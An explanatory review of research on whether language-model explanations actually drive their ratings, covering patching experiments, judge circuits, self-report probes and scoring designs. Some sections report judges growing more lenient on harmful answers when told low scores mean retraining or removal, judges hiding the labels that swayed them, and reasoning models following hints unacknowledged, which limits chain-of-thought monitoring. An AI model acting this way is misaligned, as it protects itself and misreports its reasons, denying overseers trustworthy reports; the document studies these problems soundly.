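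A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, did meet the standard on one of two interventions, but the edit was about three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the random control's, which could explain its larger effect. Eftekharizadeh is also cautious about the failures, since a failed control means that the experiment has not established a link, and the model could still use the expert's opinion in a way the test missed.

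For a keyword patch, a good control is to patch in activations from a third explanation that says "hazardous". If patching from "manageable" lowers the rating from 4.10 to 3.80 and patching from "hazardous" lowers it to 4.04, the control accounts for 0.06 of the 0.30-point drop, or 20%. The other 0.24 points are evidence of a framing effect if the confidence interval for the control's share stays low and the two patches change the activations by similar amounts. If the experimenter instead fits a general "alarming" direction to many explanations, the control is a direction fitted after shuffling the "alarming" and "mild" labels.

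### Shared judgement and separate output formats

A rating also depends on the final step that turns an internal judgement into a digit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) studied this step in five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In one example, Gemma 3 12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

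The researchers estimated how much each connection inside a model contributed to the difference in expected rating between pairs of contrasting inputs. They did this for five tasks, from judging grammar to choosing the better of two responses, with both 1-to-5 ratings and labels such as "Yes" and "No". They call the components common to both formats the Latent Evaluator and the rest Task Formatters. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections in a corrupted run recovered nearly all the difference in rating.

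Feldhus and colleagues then removed the shared components by setting their output to zero. In every model except Gemma 3 12B, cutting the shared connections step by step made the ratings collapse on all the tasks tested. To check whether the components were specific to judging, they also measured how much general knowledge the models lost and compared this with the loss from removing the same number of random components. The table shows percentage accuracy on clinical knowledge questions.

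| Model | Intact | Shared components removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 47 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79 | 82 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79 | 18 | 56 |

In Gemma 3 12B, removing the shared components did far more damage than removing random ones, so judging and knowledge seem to overlap there. Removing the shared components cost the two smallest models about 30 points of clinical accuracy, which is a lot if those components specialise in judging. Removing random components hurt these models even more, but their accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing. That removal had left them barely functional and would probably have ruined their ratings too. The evidence for a specialised evaluator is better in the two larger models that kept most of their knowledge.

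The researchers tested whether the shared components carry the judgement between formats by copying those components' activations from a prompt that led to the top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would have led to "No". In Qwen 2.5 7B, this flipped at least 99% of verdicts on four of the five tasks. In the other four models, the flip rate was 50% or lower in 17 of the 19 reported combinations of model and task, though several combinations had few usable pairs.

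Feldhus and colleagues think the failures occur because the Task Formatters block a stable underlying judgement. They concede that the shared components could instead represent the judgement differently in each format. Under Eftekharizadeh's standard, the experiment would also need a control that copies activations from a prompt that led to the lowest rating. If copying those activations also turned "No" into "Yes", the flips would not depend on a favourable judgement.

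These prompts contained no explanations, so the study doesn't test whether framing words influence ratings, but it suggests two places where they could act. "Dangerous" might change the internal judgement of the drug, or it might only make the digit 4 more likely in the output. To distinguish these effects, an experimenter could force the explanation to use "dangerous" and then "manageable", and measure both the rating and the activity along the shared judgement direction. They could also ask for a yes-or-no verdict after the same two explanations. A change in the judgement should affect both the rating and the verdict, unless the final step hides it, whereas an effect on the digit alone should change only the rating.

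### Asking for a rating changes the activations

A model's rating of its own state cannot be checked against a drug report. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probe readings in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from responses written under opposite instructions, such as to act happy or sad. After each turn they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, then deleted the question and answer before continuing the conversation.

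The researchers measured each probe's score twice, first over the model's ordinary response, before it was asked for a rating, and then at the first token of its answer. Among the combinations of model and state with a significant positive link between probe score and rating, the earlier scores explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings and the later scores explained 13.6%. Across the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

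Compared with the start of the model's next ordinary response, a rating question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as much, so the change did not come from asking about feelings. The model computes the rating from the same token at which the researchers read the probe. The probe may therefore be picking up the number that the model is about to write, which would explain why the link is stronger after the question.

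Steering along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations, by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average depending on the state. This somewhat supports Szeider's second reading, on which a self-report can reflect a real internal change, but the controls are weaker evidence for it. Martorell and Bianchi compared eight of the steering effects, from two small Llama models, with those of 20 random directions of the same length, and only four were larger than all the random ones. The rating was most closely associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when choosing among the four probes at random would give 8 on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating followed the probe for interest (0.77) far more closely than the one for wellbeing (0.10).

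For the drug, a probe of the model's internal estimate should use activations from before the request for a number. The result also adds to the doubts about inserting a user turn such as "Now give the rating", since that turn may change the activations the rating depends on.

### Shared computation without influence from the text

Training can bring a model's explanations closer to its behaviour, even if the explanations don't influence that behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change if they removed part of the input, such as a hint towards one option. The training examples described the original model, and a second part of the training kept the model's behaviour close to the original, though it still changed somewhat. On hinted questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations,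 the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time.

The researchers tested whether answering and explaining used the same internal computation by patching activations from one hinted question into another. They patched the same layer and token in two separate prompts, one asking for the answer and one asking how the answer would change without the hint. For each combination of layer and token, they calculated the normalised effect on both outputs, using logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) instead of ratings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 across all combinations. In a comparison model they trained on the explanations without holding its behaviour steady, the correlation was 0.527.

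Part of the 0.89 probably arises because both prompts contain the same question, so a token that matters for understanding it will tend to affect both outputs. The comparison model also shows a fair amount of this overlap, even though its explanations matched its own behaviour less well than they matched the original model's. The gap between 0.527 and 0.89 is therefore more informative than 0.89 alone. However, the gap comes from comparing two differently trained models, not from a matched control patch that lacks the relevant content.

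Even a perfect correlation would not show that an explanation influences an answer. Guo and colleagues obtained the answer and the explanation from separate prompts, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Their result fits the structure in which the input drives both outputs, through partly shared internal steps. "Coupling" in their title refers to this match between explanation and behaviour, not to output-channel coupling.

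The same pattern could easily arise if an experimenter patched the number of injuries in the drug report. As with the gain and loss reports, holding the explanation fixed separates the part of the effect that passes through the text from the part that bypasses it. If the patch lowers the rating from 4.1 to 3.5 when the model writes a new explanation, and to 3.6 when the original stays in place, then about 0.5 points of the drop bypass the text and only about 0.1 depends on the change in wording.

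## What a test result says about the model's reasoning

An experiment can show how far a rating moves when someone changes the explanation, but people who read explanations usually want to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes a similar gap in research that uses language models to explain human choices. A model may predict what people choose, write a plausible rationale for the choice, or identify what led to it. Wang argues that researchers often treat evidence that a model can predict or rationalize a choice as evidence that it can identify what led to it, and that a model should get credit only for the strongest claim the evidence supports.

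### The claims each result permits

The table applies Wang's rule to ratings.

| Result | What one can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword edits move the rating more than control edits do | The framing words affect the rating | Whether the explanation mentions the largest cause |
| Only rewriting or replacing the whole explanation moves the rating | Something in the explanation affects the rating | Whether the facts, the tone or a conflict with the input did it |
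| No edit moves the rating beyond a margin fixed in advance | The tested edits have a negligible effect | Whether the explanation names features that the model used |
| The input moves both the text and the rating, and the rating moves almost as much when the text stays fixed | The input affects the rating mainly by bypassing the explanation | Whether the features named in the text are the ones that mattered |

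Each claim holds only for the model, prompt, output format and inputs tested. More than one result can also be true at once. For example, a framing word may move the rating by 0.4 points while the input has a much larger effect that doesn't pass through the explanation.

Even if only whole rewrites change the rating, framing may still matter, because many small changes in framing could add up. To support the conclusion that only the facts matter, the experimenter would have to change the tone throughout, check that every fact stayed the same, and find that the rating doesn't change.

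### A strong link with the main cause missing

Suppose the drug report comes with a note saying that a senior doctor considers the treatment risky. The experimenter includes the note in half the runs and forces an explanation that uses either "manageable" or "dangerous". These are the invented mean ratings:

| | "Manageable" | "Dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| With the note | 3.7 | 4.1 |

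Replacing "manageable" with "dangerous" in the explanation raises the rating by 0.4 points with or without the note, so the explanation influences the rating. But adding the note raises it by 1.2 points. If the explanation describes six liver injuries, calls the treatment dangerous and never mentions the note, it is unfaithful even though its wording affects the rating, because it leaves out the larger influence.

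A keyword test would miss this problem, since every version of the explanation follows the same input. To find an omitted cause, the experimenter has to suspect it, change it in the input, and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Influences that explanations leave out

An early paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), showed that step-by-step reasoning can rationalise a biased answer. *The Judge Who Never Admits* looks for the same problem in model judges. Six models chose the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two stories, and gave a brief reason. Each text had a made-up label, unrelated to its quality, that gave a date (1950 or 2025) or described the author.

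The study used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. The verdict shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped. The study also recorded how often the judge mentioned the label in its reasons. The table shows some of the results.

| Label and texts | Judge | Size of verdict shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
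|---|---|---|---|
| Date, factual answers | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| Date, factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| Date, stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Education, factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 51 | 76% |
| Education, stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Education, stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5% |
| Ethnicity, factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku strongly preferred stories labelled as recent but never gave the date as a reason. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in almost half its reasons, even though the ethnicity label hardly changed its choices. Whether a reason mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to whether the label affected the model's choices.

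Qwen3-235B gave its reason after making its choice, but it could still have reported the label's influence. The percentages cover all the judgements, including those that the label didn't change, so we can't tell how often Qwen3-235B mentioned the date when the date made a difference. The rows with 0% are an exception, because none of their reasons mentioned the date.

Dates may also matter for factual questions, since an answer from 1950 could be out of date. This might justify some of the preference for recent answers, but not the failure to mention it. It is harder to see why a story's date should affect its quality.

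### What judges do when told of the consequences

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested a different omitted influence, the stated consequences of the judge's scores. Three models judged 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses included good answers, refusals, subtly harmful answers and openly harmful ones. Each model judged every response under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgements. One prompt was neutral. The other three said that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

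The warnings made the judges somewhat more lenient. The largest effect on the two safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which judged subtly harmful answers to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. It called 33.1% of the answers unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt included a warning that high scores would lead to release. The drop of 9.8 percentage points is about 15 of 150 answers.

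That result is a poor guide to the usual effect. On WildGuard, the other safety benchmark, the same judge with the same warning labeled slightly more of the subtly harmful answers unsafe (37.2%, up from 34.9%). Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, depending on the judge and the warning. Recalculating the averages from their full results gives smaller drops, from 0.3 to 2.6 points. Most of the published averages for Qwen 2.5 72B match its HarmBench results alone, which may explain the difference.

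The direction of change is still fairly consistent. In the full results, the share called unsafe fell in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and warning, rose in 16 and did not change in 10. These results are not independent, because all three warnings share the same neutral run.

Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text for terms such as "retrain", "shut down" and "millions of users" to see whether it mentioned the warnings. They found no matches in 4,560 judgements. A keyword search can miss paraphrases, but the lack of any matches is surprising because the search terms included "consequence" and "production", ordinary words likely to appear by chance in thousands of texts about harmful requests. Someone should read a sample of the saved reasoning to rule out a fault in the search before relying on this result.

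After giving a verdict, the judges also scored each response from 1 to 5 and then gave a one-sentence reason. The analysis used the scores only when a verdict was unreadable. Publishing the average scores would show whether the warnings also changed the ratings when the verdict stayed the same.

### Explanations that inform without influencing

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't influence the rating. Suppose the model rates the drug 4 and then writes that six patients developed liver injury. That sentence came too late to affect the rating, but it suggests that the model would rate the drug lower if the report had no liver injuries. An experimenter can test this by removing the injuries from the report. If such predictions are usually right, the explanations help people understand how the model rates drugs.

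Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a test of this kind with yes-or-no questions. A judge, either a person or a model, saw a question (such as "Do all birds fly?"), the tested model's answer, and a follow-up question (such as "Do some birds fly?"). The judge predicted the tested model's answer to the follow-up, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

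The explanations improved predictions by people and model judges. A weaker judge's accuracy rose by an average of 30.2 percentage points with reasoning the model wrote before its answer, and by 31.5 with justifications it wrote afterwards. For a stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. The justifications were at least as helpful as the reasoning, even though they could not have caused the answers.

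These gains may partly reflect a greater willingness to guess. Judges could decline to predict, and the accuracy figures seem to count this as an error. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than guessing. An explanation may also help by supplying facts about birds rather than information about the model. It would be useful to compare the model's explanation with one for the same answer by someone who knows the subject but has never seen the model.

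Explanations can also point to a pattern in the scoring. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared a model judge's scores with human ratings of how well interpretations matched what a speaker had meant. When people rated an interpretation highly and the model didn't, the model's explanation often cited information "not explicitly stated" as a flaw. The paper concludes that the judge penalised reasonable inferences and over-rewarded interpretations that stayed close to the speaker's words. The explanations helped identify this pattern, whether or not the phrase itself lowered any scores. An experimenter could test for the pattern by adding a reasonable inference to an interpretation and checking whether the score falls.

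Asking a judge whether an explanation's reasons are correct is a much weaker check than asking whether changing the facts it names would alter the outcome. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three model judges read explanations of why a system had denied a request. They rated the stated reasons as correct (4 or 5 out of 5) in 84% to 89% of cases. An explanation counted as helpful if changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved. The correctness ratings barely distinguished helpful explanations from unhelpful ones, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. One judge reached an AUC of 0.96 when asked directly whether the changes would alter the outcome.

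All the denials had several causes, so an explanation could give a true reason but leave out too many others. The liver injuries might also be a true reason for the drug's rating of 4. But if the rating would stay at 4 without them because of the doctor's note, a reader who relied on the explanation would predict the wrong rating for a report with no injuries.

### How well people can tell which words mattered

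People who read a model's reasoning tend to form views about which parts led to others. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how accurate these views are in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for simple maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on the later sentence.

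Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. For each question, they tried to pick the one of four marked sentences that had influenced a later marked sentence. They also saw how the later sentence would begin without that influence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI helped. At least half the participants agreed on an answer for 25 of the questions, but they were right on only 40% of those.

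One question concerns a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model continues with "So first, maybe I should find ..." instead of the marked sentence. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but deleting that sentence makes no difference, presumably because the distance is also in the problem.

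This example suggests that the test partly measures the order in which a model writes things. The model may still mention the 60 metres one sentence later, and the test doesn't measure whether the deletion changes the final answer. People could be bad at guessing what a model will write next but better at identifying which information its answer depends on. They also did considerably better with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (37.8%) than with Qwen's (20.9%), so the average of 29% doesn't describe either model well.

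A similar test for ratings would show people an explanation and ask which of four words, if replaced, would change the rating most. The experimenter could then compare their answers with the measured effect of each replacement. Until someone runs such a test, a reader's impression that "dangerous" must have raised the rating deserves little weight.

### When marks and comments don't match

The same question applies to human explanations. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, examined 400 sets of marks and comments by ten expert tutors on 100 school essays. The tutors scored each essay on ten criteria, such as plot and characters, and highlighted passages as evidence. The researchers used a formula to reconstruct the overall mark from the scores and passages. Removing the criterion scores changed the reconstructed mark a lot, but removing the passages hardly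 changed it. The researchers suggest that the passages may be mostly after-the-fact justification.

Much of this difference comes from the formula itself. For each criterion, it gives every highlighted passage the same value (the tutor's score as a share of the maximum) and averages these values. One tutor highlighted four passages about characters and gave a third of the available marks, so the average was one-third. Removing three of the passages leaves it at one-third, so the result doesn't show whether the passages influenced the tutor. To find out, researchers would have to change the passages in the essay and ask for a new mark.

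Model ratings can create the same illusion. If a program adds up scores for separate criteria, the total depends on those scores, whatever the written comments contain. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) uses a more direct test for models that rate teaching quality. It asks a language model which sentences in a lesson transcript matter most, deletes them from the input, and compares the result with that of deleting the sentences picked by SHAP. SHAP is a standard method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a score.

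### Useful evidence or after-the-fact account

Several kinds of result support the view that explanations are useful evidence. Terentowicz and colleagues found that rewriting a model's list of errors can change most of its scores. Writing an explanation can also make verdicts more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that normally explained their verdicts first became less consistent on both easy and hard comparisons when told to give only the verdict. The gains in Hong and Roth's experiment suggest that explanations also contain information about how a model will answer other questions.

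The best reply is that an explanation can do all this without giving the real causes of the rating. If one system made the predictions and another wrote persuasive reasons for them, as in Wang's example, the pair could pass tests of both prediction and plausibility. An experimenter could check for this by giving a second model the drug report and the rating, without the original explanation, and asking it to explain the rating. If people predict the first model's other ratings equally well from either explanation, there is no sign that the original contains special information about how the model reached its rating.

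Those who see explanations as mostly after-the-fact accounts cite the omitted cues and findings that a model's answer is often predictable before it writes any reasoning. They could also cite *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini acted as judges. The models' verdicts were very stable when they were asked again neutrally, but they reversed 49% of them when the experimenters argued for the other response. The new justifications often had little in common with the old ones, which Dutta and Moharir take as a sign of rationalisation.

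We would also expect little overlap from a judge that had honestly changed its mind, because the reasons for preferring one response should differ from the reasons for preferring the other. An explanation written afterwards can be accurate, and leaving out one influence doesn't make the stated reasons false. The evidence supports the sceptics' claim that explanations can omit large influences, but not the stronger claim that the text never matters. It makes sense to treat each stated reason as a hypothesis about the rating and test it by changing the corresponding fact in the input.

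### Monitoring written reasoning

The same disagreement affects AI safety, where researchers hope to detect bad behaviour by reading what a model writes before it acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, call this a "new and fragile opportunity" in the title of their paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), showed that reasoning models can follow hidden hints without acknowledging them, which limits what this monitoring can detect.

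Incomplete explanations can still be useful for monitoring. If a model writes that it plans to leak a file, a person should investigate, even though the plan may not have affected what the model did next. The absence of such a sentence is much less informative. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's reasons never mentioned the date, although the date label shifted its choices between stories by 71 points.

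Written reasoning is probably easier to monitor when the model needs it to do the task, as GPT-4 did for three-digit multiplication in Fu and colleagues' tests. Monitoring is harder when the model rates a drug from a short report, because something can influence the number without appearing in the written reasoning.

### Computing the rating from listed errors

Instead of testing whether a rating depends on its explanation, a designer can compute the rating from the explanation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TIGERScore*, trained two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to do this when evaluating machine-written text. For each error it finds, the model gives the location, the type of error, an explanation with a suggested correction, and a penalty between −5 and −0.5. The final score is the sum of the penalties:

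score = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ

where sᵢ is the penalty for error i and m is the number of errors. A text with no listed errors scores 0. If the model lists errors with penalties of −3 and −1, the score is −4, and removing the second error from the list raises it to −3. No influence can reach the total without changing the list.

On seven tasks, Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with reference ratings, most of which came from people. They used Kendall's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. The table shows the correlation multiplied by 100.

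| Task | TIGERScore 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 31.29 | 29.32 |
| Translation | 36.50 | 35.38 |
| Describing data | 36.43 | 32.26 |
| Long answers | 33.17 | 35.85 |
| Maths | 21.58 | 46.63 |
| Following instructions | 41.84 | 49.50 |
| Stories | 35.33 | 25.69 |
| Average | 33.73 | 36.38 |

GPT-4 has the higher average only because of maths. Without that task, TIGERScore averages 35.8 and GPT-4 averages 34.7. A Llama 2 model of the same size that was not trained on TIGERScore's 42,000 examples averages only 16.9 across all seven tasks, so the training made a large difference. GPT-4 wrote the error lists in those examples.

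These figures don't isolate the effect of computing the score from a list, because the models differ in size and training. A direct test would train the same Llama model on the same texts, once to list errors and once to give a single overall score. It would also be worth testing whether adding up the penalties is the best way to combine them. Jiang and colleagues note that long texts often contain several errors, whereas the model may treat a short text as one big error. Five small errors at −1 each count the same as one critical error at −5, but people may not judge them to be equally bad.

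Framing words can also influence the total under this method. The model chooses each penalty itself, and if it has just described an error as "disastrous", it may choose −4 instead of −2. The total would then depend on the stated reasons, as intended, but part of it would come from a word that adds no facts. A designer could prevent this by having a program assign a fixed penalty to each type of error, but mild and serious errors of the same type would then receive the same penalty.

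### Rating from the explanation alone

The other design extends the evidence-first protocol of Tapwal and colleagues by splitting it into two calls. The second call receives the first call's explanation but not the report, and rates the drug. The report can then affect the rating only through the explanation.

No published study appears to have measured how much accuracy numerical ratings lose when the second call reads only the explanation. The loss will depend on what the explanations leave out. Suppose that in 50 of 100 drug reports most of the injured patients recovered, and the correct rating is 3 for those reports and 4 for the rest. If only 25 of those 50 reports have explanations that mention recovery, the other 75 explanations don't mention it. The second call can do no better than rate all 75 as 4, which is wrong for 25 of them. A model that read the reports could get all 100 right.

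The loss of information could be large in practice. In Kraisingkorn and colleagues' coupon task, most rationales left out the strongest predictor, so a second call given only those rationales would have had to predict most customers' behaviour without it. Asking the first call to cover a fixed list of topics, such as injuries, recoveries and the number of patients, should reduce the loss.

Separating the calls can also remove helpful context. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, one judge answered whether each explanation would change the outcome, then rated the explanation's quality. Its quality ratings identified the helpful explanations with an AUC of 0.94. When the judge rated quality in a separate call, the AUC fell to 0.89.

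### Why the reasons may still be wrong

Making the rating depend on the model's reasons does not make those reasons true. People checked 459 errors that TIGERScore had listed and found problems with 164 of them, or 36%. The 13-billion-parameter model also listed errors in about half of the reference texts, and in about three-quarters of those for maths, although Jiang and colleagues treated the reference texts as free of errors. Each false error lowers the score, so the score exactly matches the explanation even though the explanation is wrong.

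The reasons can also be true but selected to fit a conclusion. If the doctor's note pushes the first call toward a high-risk conclusion, that call may list all six liver injuries and leave out the recoveries. The second call then rates the drug 4 because of that selective list, so the note influences the rating even though the second call never receives it. Checking each statement against the report would find no mistakes, so to detect the influence, the experimenter has to run the first call with and without the note and compare which facts it lists.
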